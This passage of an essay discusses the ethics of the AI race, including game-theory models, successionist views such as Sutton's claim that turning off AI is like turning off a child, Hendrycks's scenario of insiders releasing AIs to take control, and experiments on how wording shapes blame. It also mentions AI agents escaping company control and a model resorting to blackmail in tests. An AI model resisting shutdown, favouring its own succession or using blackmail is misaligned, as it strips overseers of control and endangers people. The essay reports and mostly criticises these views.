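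Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve a country's own interests. Two of the seven authors have posts at the institute Tegmark leads. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how far one country is ahead and how much the winner gains. The result is four possible "worlds":

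- In **Safe Harmony**, both countries pause, whatever the other does.
- In **Trust**, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up.
- In **Preemption**, both race.

The first, second and fourth worlds roughly match the rows of the table above, in reverse order. Subversion does not appear in the table because the worked game has no leader. A leader gains little by cutting corners, but a country that is behind may see a rival's pause as its only chance.

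Their formulas also give thresholds for pausing. In a winner-take-all race between two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, each should pause if its rival does, provided catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is above about 8.9, each should pause even if its rival races. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country gains less by hurrying when it is less sure what it takes to build superintelligence.

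The model's "pause" sounds more like careful development than a ban, because in the evenly matched case a country that pauses against a racer still wins about 18% of the time. The model therefore doesn't show that a moratorium would be easy, even though most people would say that extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If a pausing country had no chance of winning, racing would always be the better reply to a racer in this model, however terrible the catastrophe, because pausing would do nothing to prevent it. Safe Harmony would disappear, and the countries would again have to trust each other.

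Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but most of the official actions they list, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk and the founding of national safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024. In September 2026 Donald Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

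Researchers at RAND, an American think tank that often advises the military, have modelled the race too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares national strategies under different beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding existential risks to its model could create conditions for cooperation, as happens in the worked game when the risk rises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. That resilience would help against a rival's weapons, but if Tegmark is right about losing control, it is hard to see how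 a country could ride that out.

### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that players respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants and had each choose between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

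The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. They had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who started unsafely tended to continue. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these patterns.

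An unsafe player in the experiment endangered only their own winnings, so this was not a suicide race. A shared catastrophe might have made people more careful, or less careful by leaving them at the mercy of a reckless opponent. The players were also individuals rather than governments with advisers. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that convincing leaders of a higher risk will be enough to stop them. Raising the risk from 5% to 30% changes what a sensible country does in the worked game, but raising it from 60% to 90% in the laboratory changed very little, and players responded to each other instead.

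### Racing for safety's sake

In the "suicide race" argument, the racers on both sides are to blame. Once humanity is extinct, Tegmark told Davies, "who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American". Rendall and colleagues make a similar point more soberly. They name three dangers of a race: that a rival wins it, that it leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI. Earlier arms races also carried the first two dangers, but only the third could make the winner lose as well.

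Calling AI development a "suicide race" also blames people who race because they want AI to be safe. In a post called *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark describes a "Camp A" whose members want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it. One reader shared the post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The reader concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement belonged in Camp A, and no longer identified with the movement.

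Camp A replies that a careful developer who stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. The worked game can test this. Suppose a careful winner brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and a careless winner brings 40%. The careful country's expected payoff is -46 if it leaves the race to the careless one, and -23.5 if it joins and wins half the time. Joining is better, and calling it suicidal would be unfair, since it improves everyone's chances of survival.

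The reply fails if competition makes both sides hurry. If the careful country's risk rises to 30% under pressure and the careless country's to 70%, joining brings -48, slightly worse than staying out. So the careful racer has to show that its presence makes the eventual winner safer, even after counting the extra speed it forces on everyone else. It also has to be right that it is the careful one, which both sides can believe about themselves even though at most one can be right.

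How much blame a racer deserves depends on which game it is really playing, because not every game leaves it a real alternative. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that holds back alone gets the worst result of all, so it has a fair excuse for racing, though not for refusing an agreement that it could enforce. In a trust dilemma it has an excuse only if it had good reason to expect the other side to race, and a country that never tried to find out has a poor one. If holding back is better whatever the rival does, "they would have done it anyway" excuses nothing. (Most of the people who would die in any of these games are not racing at all.)

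American companies and politicians who justify racing by saying that China is racing therefore need good evidence that it is. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and urged the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, an American race justified by fear of a Chinese one could cause China to start racing.

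## The dispute over replacement and over who "we" are, 2015 to 2026

Both sides of the argument about racing treat human extinction as a loss, but a few influential people in AI are less sure. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, lost Elon Musk's friendship over the question at one of Musk's birthday parties. Page accused Musk of speciesism, meaning that he favoured humans over future digital life merely because he was human. Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human", according to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relies on *The New York Times*, places the quarrel at a three-day celebration in the Napa Valley in 2015. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, dates it to 2013.

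In his reply, Musk admits the charge but doesn't explain why it is no fault. Page did have an argument. Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes him as believing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that restraining it would be wrong, and that people should let the best minds win. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* adds that he reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". Much of this comes from people who disagreed with him, including Tegmark, and Page might put it less crudely.

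### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has made the case publicly and at length. He works at the University of Alberta and helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Taproot Edmonton's *The Pulse* (2023) reports that Sutton thinks of advanced AI as a creation of humanity, like a child, rather than something against it. He hopes it will teach people something fundamental, as grown children sometimes do. He asked a journalist whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a talk in which he said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually take their place as our "successors".

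He also argues in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* that central authorities set up to control AI would probably abuse their power or impose too many rules, so people should prefer cooperation among many independent parties. He thinks the change is coming anyway. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

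On this view, replacement is not an invasion, because the AIs that replace us come from our own society. It is not suicide either, because what mattered about humanity carries on, much as Hans Moravec said of his robot heirs. Sutton told Jacobin that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans".

In 2023 he suggested that fears of extinction were unfounded and that the future would hold "mostly good things". But when the journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that if people really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". He had already asked in a 2015 talk whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

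Sutton and Page are right that if a machine could suffer, being made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering, a point their critics tend to skip. But someone who gives no weight to species cannot count being human against anyone either. Killing a person would still be as bad as killing an equally conscious machine, and killing eight billion people would be roughly eight billion times as bad. To conclude "let the best minds win", Page needs the further premise that better minds may push aside lesser ones, and hardly anybody accepts that premise when it is applied to a professor and a toddler.

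The comparison with children has a different weakness. Most of the risk of having a child falls on the parents' own household, courts and police deal with children who grow up dangerous, and no child threatens to displace every other family. If succession were inevitable, there would be no need to persuade people not to resist it.

Sutton's distrust of central control is harder to answer, since an authority able to halt AI everywhere would be frightening. But that distrust also counts against his own position, because a handful of companies now decide whether humanity will have successors and what they will be like, which is about as centralised as a decision of that size could be.

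### How many people think this

In the essay that Slashdot quotes, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". At dinners and parties he has often heard AI researchers say that it is unjust to favour humans and that we should get out of the way. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, guesses that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally better than we are, and another one in twenty because they think it will be fitter to survive.

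The second group overlaps with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known advocate, Guillaume Verdon, says people should follow the "will of the universe" towards more intelligence and greater energy use. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of these positions, points out that the plan could fail by its own standard, because competing AIs might fight each other and waste the energy that accelerationists want them to use well. Nick Bostrom had described another way for it to fail, a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, which would leave humanity without a successor.

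### Hendrycks's charge against the utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, director of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026) that the accelerationists are less of a threat than people who want to do good.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it. If AIs become sentient and can get more pleasure from a watt of electricity than humans can, the theory favours giving the electricity to the AIs. Philosophers have long argued against utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature so good at turning resources into pleasure that the theory would require giving it everything. Hendrycks thinks AI could make such a creature real. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom call it a "super-beneficiary" and discuss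 a compromise that gives such beings 99.99% of resources and leaves humans 0.01%.

Hendrycks argues that a utilitarian might refuse that compromise, even though it seems to keep everybody safe while giving up little, because nobody can control outcomes so exactly. To illustrate with invented numbers, reserving 0.01% of the universe for humans would reduce the possible total of wellbeing by one part in ten thousand. If the precautions needed to protect humans also lowered the chance of reaching the blissful future from 50% to 49%, they would reduce the expected total by one part in fifty, two hundred times as much as the reserve itself. Somebody who only adds up wellbeing might gladly accept the reserve and still refuse the precautions.

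Hendrycks imagines a scenario in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians inside a company think this would lock in a worse future, so they release AIs that can take control. He calls the utilitarians' influence an "insider threat".

Hendrycks's argument about utilitarian theory is stronger than his evidence that utilitarians shape AI development. That evidence is a list of connections between AI companies and effective altruism. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations, and Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky. We can infer little from these relationships about what any of them would do with a superintelligence. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, so he is warning about a temptation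 rather than accusing anyone.

Effective altruists answered on the movement's own forum. The best reply was that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue whatever arbitrary aim its training had left in it, which would serve nobody's welfare, including its own. So even someone who wants a universe full of happy machines has good reason to solve the control problem first rather than hurry. Another reader pointed out that a utilitarian might doubt that AIs can feel anything, or fear that they will mostly suffer, and so want humans to stay in charge. A third objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and said that slave owners would have disliked them too.

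The first reply refutes anyone who would build a superintelligence carelessly and call the result progress. It does not address the case that worries Hendrycks most, in which the builders believe, perhaps correctly, that they have made a happy and well-meaning AI and that the public is in its way.

Hendrycks's remedies are weaker than his diagnosis. He suggests that the American government could block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do most AI research and the companies depend less on particular employees. Few people would want officials vetting engineers for their moral philosophy. He also recommends "Eigenism", which weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. This allows parents to put their own children first, which almost everyone thinks is acceptable. But critics on the forum noticed that, by the theory's own figures, the family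 dog can matter about three-quarters as much as all strangers from other cultures combined.

The title refers to suicide, but the essay accuses a small group of endangering everyone else. It concludes that such a group should not be allowed to "gamble the future of human civilization".

### What counts as human, and who agreed

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about extinction, asks what people mean by "human" when they say they want to prevent human extinction. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, use the word for any intelligent life that comes from Earth, or for any descendants with at least our moral standing, including machines. Under that definition, an AI could kill every person alive without causing human extinction. Torres thinks this would be more like genocide than omnicide, since "humanity" would officially survive.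 Two people can therefore both promise to prevent extinction while one works to replace our species. For this reason, Torres suggests that longtermism and transhumanism may deserve to be called pro-extinctionist.

*Unpicking Extinction* explains that Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. In Torres's view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. The successionist's main excuse therefore fails, because nothing that happens afterwards can make up for the killing. But the view also implies that the end of humanity would be no misfortune if every couple on Earth freely decided to have no children, which many people will find hard to believe.

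Even most philosophers who think the world would be better without us oppose using force to bring that about. David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, accepts human extinction if it happens because people stop having children, but not if somebody kills them. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* likewise could not regard anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor.

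The childless ending is the only one here that comes close to species suicide, because everybody would have chosen it. The endings that Tegmark and Hinton fear would not be suicide, because most of the people a superintelligence might kill do not build AI, have never agreed to the risk and in many cases have never heard of the companies involved. Günther Anders made much the same point about the bomb in 1956.

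Even if the phrase is only a figure of speech, it changes how blame is shared out. If the blame for eight billion deaths is divided equally among eight billion people, each is answerable for one death. If it is divided among 10,000 executives, engineers and officials, each is answerable for 800,000. Blame does not actually divide this way, since two people who plan a murder are each guilty of the whole of it, but the first calculation shows how saying "we" can hide responsibility for a crime. Nobody can dismiss or sue humanity as a whole, whereas a board can dismiss a chief executive and a court can hear a case against a company, as several courts have now been asked to do.

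### The driver and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the danger without using "we". He imagines a taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives. A canal bridge has begun to open, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

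He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks three differences between the cases make Altman's duty of restraint stronger. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI model. The possible benefits and harms are both far greater. And unlike the driver, who asked his passengers, Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people concerned.

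The second is open to dispute. A useful new technology is worth much more than five minutes, and a passenger with a dying child in the back might well tell the driver to jump. Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist, accepts up to a 2% chance that AI wipes out humanity, because he thinks AI might save us from other dangers. He calls the largest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström replies that a limit of this kind cannot apply separately to each product. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, 35 releases would bring humanity's chance of survival just below one half.

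Häggström does not demand that the risk be zero. Crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in world catastrophe, and he would not object to a risk of that size. He finds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone harder to judge. It amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but he distrusts calculations that multiply very small probabilities by enormous harms, so he declines to name his own limit. He thinks the risk from current AI development is far above that limit, well into double-digit percentages, and that the companies should have to prove otherwise before they release anything.

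OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and the model did not take over the world. A driver who jumps a gap and lands safely has still risked his passengers' lives. After several safe landings they could reasonably trust his driving more, but how much more depends on whether the gap stays the same width. Developers intend each model to be more capable than the last, so earlier safe releases are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

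The gamble framing has an advantage over Tegmark's "suicide race", which is literally true only if whoever builds superintelligence is bound to lose control of it. The charge against the driver holds even if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, because it requires only that the risk is large enough to matter and that the people exposed to it never agreed to bear it. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well can accept both claims.

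Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and the patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth had the same right over new technology, one person could stop any large project, but without that right some people bear a risk they rejected. Häggström concludes that the medical rule does not fit and calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be much better than consulting nobody, but even a well-informed American election would give people in Nigeria no say. He also proposes binding international agreements, which would come closer to giving them one, at least where governments answer to their citizens.

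### A resignation

Jacob Coxon used the gamble framing publicly when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though headlines tended to conflate his story with that of a safety researcher. His statement, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, accused both companies of irresponsibility. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," he wrote, "and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

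Coxon uses "they" for the people running the race and "ours" for the lives at stake, a distinction that would be lost if he used "we" for both. He was one of "them" until that day, and his three years of pretraining research had presumably made the models more capable, so he bears some causal responsibility for what he now condemns.

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

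The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Nobody who writes that can later plead ignorance. Hubinger is like a driver who announces a one-in-ten chance of a crash and keeps driving because he thinks a worse driver would replace him. That may be true, and his staying could then be best for the passengers, but it doesn't settle whether the car should be on that road. Stanciuc calls the situation "a trap" rather than hypocrisy, since nobody inside believes they can stop alone. But people who are trapped usually call for outside help. The better test of a company's good faith is how hard it works for rules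 that would stop everyone, including itself.

### Blaming billionaires

Jonathan Cook, a British journalist, named the gamblers more exactly in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned. The title ends "Dumb billionaires are doing that all by themselves". According to the subtitle, the super-rich have already wrecked the planet in pursuit of power and profit, and AI gives them a new tool to hasten "their story – and ours" to its end.

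The essay expresses more fear of AI than its title suggests. Cook writes that a superintelligence would probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants, and that no one would know what it was up to. This is hard to reconcile with calling it a tool, because a tool serves its owner, and the superintelligence he describes would be as dangerous to a billionaire as to anyone else. He can fairly blame the owners for building it, but not on the ground that they will be able to use it.

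Cook gives good reasons to think the warnings are probably sincere. Some sceptics think the companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and attract investors. Cook replies that the companies seemed keen to keep quiet about their recent loss of control over AI agents until whistleblowers and others exposed it. He adds that they had lobbied hard against laws that such news makes more likely, and that runaway agents seem to scare investors off. That September, the heads of the leading companies agreed to slow down and admit outside evaluators, and Cook suspected them of trying to avoid regulation by others.

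Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, blames many of the same people but draws a different conclusion. She argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. Catastrophe and present harms compete for attention less than she implies. A law that required companies to prove their systems safe, or to admit inspectors to their data centres, would help against both. She is right, though, that chief executives who talk about the end of the world are seldom answering questions about current problems such as electricity bills.

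Personal greed explains only part of the race, so replacing the billionaires with poorer people who held the same opinions might change very little. Häggström lists other motives, including the belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway and each company's belief that it would build it more safely than its rivals. In the history he cites, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI.

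### What is left of "we"

A defender of the collective "we" can say that the taxi story makes the passengers seem too innocent, because some of the public were offering AI companies money to hurry and the government was encouraging them. Millions of customers pay for the companies' products. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and the Trump administration was eager to beat China.

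This is a fair correction, but it does not justify the word "suicide", because these groups knew different things and had different choices. A government that has heard the warnings can forbid the companies from taking the risk, so it has the weakest excuse of anyone outside them. An investor who buys shares after reading Hubinger's estimate is knowingly funding the risk, although the sale would probably go ahead without that one buyer. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with job applications has not agreed to the risk. A great many people are not customers, investors or voters in any country where the companies work.

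The better defence of "we" rests on forward-looking responsibility, which people can share without sharing the blame. If a tenant stores petrol in the cellar of a block of flats, saying "We are burning down our own building" would falsely blame most of the neighbours, but it would still make sense to say "We have to get this out of the cellar."

Häggström uses the word in the second way. He asks what "the rest of us" should do about the companies, and his first answer is to tell them to stop. He doubts that this will be enough, so he also wants strict regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, and binding international agreements soon after. He takes polls to suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, would support slowing down, and he wants people to organise that support into political pressure.

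Such a duty can turn into blame. Neighbours who smell petrol in a building for a year and say nothing are partly to blame when it burns, though less than the man who put the petrol there. People can also neglect the duty, because one that everybody shares is easy to leave to somebody else. It has to be heavier for those with more power to act. A senator whose committee oversees the companies can call their executives to testify and draft a law, whereas a nurse in Manila can sign a petition. If the petition fails, nobody should tell her that she helped to kill herself.

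## Experiments on wording, blame and concern, 2011 to 2026

People who argue over the word "we" assume that wording changes whom people blame. Experiments can test this assumption, and psychologists have run related ones for more than a decade, at first on topics other than AI. The best known is about crime in an invented city.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students in California a short report on rising crime in a city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly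 proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

The choice of metaphor therefore changed the answer of roughly one student in six, though most students in both groups wanted enforcement. The result was similar when 253 American adults read reports that differed by a single word. Enforcement was the choice of 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". Only 7% of these adults said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most cited the crime figures instead.

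The word seems to influence readers only when it describes the problem. When people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that used neither word, the two groups' proposals did not differ. In another experiment, people chose which aspect of the city to investigate, and 40% of those who read the beast metaphor chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read the virus metaphor. That gap disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. If the same is true of AI, calling it an alien in a headline should influence readers more than doing so in the closing paragraph.

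Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word could be responsible. The rest of the report said the city's "defense systems have weakened", which fits both an animal attack and an infection, and they thought such phrases might be reinforcing the metaphor. They removed those phrases from half of their texts and added a plain version in which crime was "a problem". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's views both before and after reading.

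Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whatever the report called crime. The first three experiments had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to detect one, so small samples do not fully explain the result.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion on crime had since shifted, and reported two new experiments in which the metaphors still had an influence. They argued that researchers need up-to-date information on how people see the issue. That is reasonable, but it also means the result can depend heavily on the researchers' categories. The 2013 study counted neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement, but someone else might have counted them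 as community reform.

A single metaphor can probably change some people's choice of policy, but the effect is small enough that competent researchers disagree about whether it exists. It could be larger for superintelligence, because few people have settled opinions about it, while almost everyone has some about crime. It could also be smaller, because people who have never thought about an AI treaty may not see one as the answer to a "suicide race".

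### The painter and the doctor

None of these studies measured blame. The evidence that grammar affects blame is better than the evidence about beasts and viruses, at least when the culprit is human. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which Mrs Smith starts a fire while reaching for a napkin. Readers blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Another team has since replicated the result.

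In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of describing an AI system as the one that acts. They based their story on Christie's 2018 sale of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait advertised as the creation of an algorithm, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the picture, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose published code Obvious had apparently reused.

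Some participants read a version of the story in which the AI was a tool that a human artist used, and others read one in which it was an artist that acted for itself. The second version led people to hold the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, but they also held the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible. When they divided $400,000 among the people involved, as a prize or as a fine, they likewise gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. Making an AI sound like an agent can take responsibility away from some humans, but it can also draw attention to whoever made the AI.

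This does not settle whether talk of alien minds shields AI companies, as critics say it does. In the story, the artist trained the system and the technologist wrote the algorithm that made the training possible. A company such as OpenAI does both jobs, so the experiment gives one reason to expect it to gain blame and another to expect it to lose some. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in how the text described it. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the most serious harm they considered was a breach of copyright.

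Petersen and Almor used a more serious case and asked directly about the company. In their story, a chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the tool version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company appears more prominently as the system's creator. Student participants then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they themselves had with AI.

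Only the students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when they read the agent version. That fits the idea that people treat a system as a person when they have no better way to understand it. Petersen and Almor also conclude that agent wording led all the students to hold the company less responsible, and that this effect was strongest among those with more experience. This second conclusion, which would matter a good deal to anyone who writes about AI, is shaky.

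The raw averages differ in the opposite direction. Readers of the agent version gave the company an average blame score of 72 out of 100, and readers of the tool version gave it 69. But the scores varied widely and each group had about 60 people, so chance could easily produce a three-point gap. The averages therefore do not show that agent wording increases blame on the company either.

The conclusion comes from a statistical model that accounts for experience, so it can legitimately differ from the averages. One term in the model is the effect of the wording at a particular level of experience, and another is how that effect changes as experience grows. In the model of company blame, these two terms have opposite signs, so the wording's effect on students at the starting level must shrink among those with more experience, and may even reverse. If the wording lowered everyone's blame, and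 lowered it more as experience grew, the two terms would have the same sign.

The model of the AI's own responsibility suggests a possible explanation. Its two terms have the same pattern of signs as those in the company model, and Petersen and Almor interpret them to mean that agent wording *raised* the responsibility that inexperienced students assigned to the AI. If they coded the two versions of the story the same way in both models, the company result should mean that agent wording made inexperienced students blame the company more and experienced students blame it less. That would also fit the raw averages, since most of the students had little experience, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100. The data are public, so somebody could check. Until then, the study does not establish whether agent wording increases or decreases blame on a company.

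The study's sample also limits its findings. The 122 participants were students in psychology and linguistics classes at one American university. That number excludes 35 people who did not finish or could not recall the story. Both versions of the story also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which gave every reader a strong hint about whom to blame.

### What a larger study found

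Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with more natural texts. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix, into human-like and neutral versions. Where the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. Some questions described a harm involving AI and asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system from most to least responsible.

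The wording made almost no difference to these rankings. Among people who read about language models, the developer's average rank on a scale from 1 to 3 changed by 0.03 after the human-like version and 0.04 after the neutral one.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors because an ordinary significance test cannot distinguish "no effect" from "not enough data". A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. Here, one hypothesis was that the wording had no effect on the developer's rank, and the other was that it had some effect, typically about a quarter of a rank. With both kinds of technology combined, the results were 6.4 times as probable if there was no effect, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 86% sure that there was none. The factors for the user and the AI were 6.7 and 7.3. All three are moderate evidence by the convention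 the researchers followed, where a factor above 3 is moderate and one above 10 is strong.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the second hypothesis predicts. For the texts about language models alone, the Bayes factor for the developer was 4.9. When the researchers halved the predicted effect, it fell to 2.6, which counts as inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on blame, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

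A fifth group, 97 of the study's 815 participants, instead read extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report of experiments in which a model resorted to blackmail. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their rankings of users and developers stayed about the same, and the evidence on the AI's rank was inconclusive.

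The rankings are a poor test of whether frightening people about AI changes whom they hold responsible. The questions concerned matters such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and a new fear of extinction is no reason to change one's mind about who is to blame for that. The rankings also left out governments and the public, who share the blame in the species-suicide framing. And a ranking shows only the order of blame, so it would not change if a reader came to blame everyone twice as much.

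Hou and colleagues found no clear change in fear of losing control of AI among people who read about its dangers. However, they used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme, such as the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 among those who had read about the dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other four groups. The alarming texts may well have increased fear of losing control, but comparing each group only with its own earlier answers would miss this.

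All participants lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had no background in computing. They took 38 minutes on average and gave their final answers straight after reading. A single session cannot show whether a change of opinion lasts until the following week, or how seeing the same wording in the news every day for years affects people.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, a metaphor's effect depends largely on whether it changes the substance or only the style. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" alters no claim about how dangerous AI is or who is making it, but replacing an alien fleet with a suicide race alters such claims, because a race has runners who could stop. Tegmark's and Hinton's comparisons carry some substance, so the weak effect of human-like wording does not show that their effect would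 be weak too.

### Whether warnings of extinction worry people

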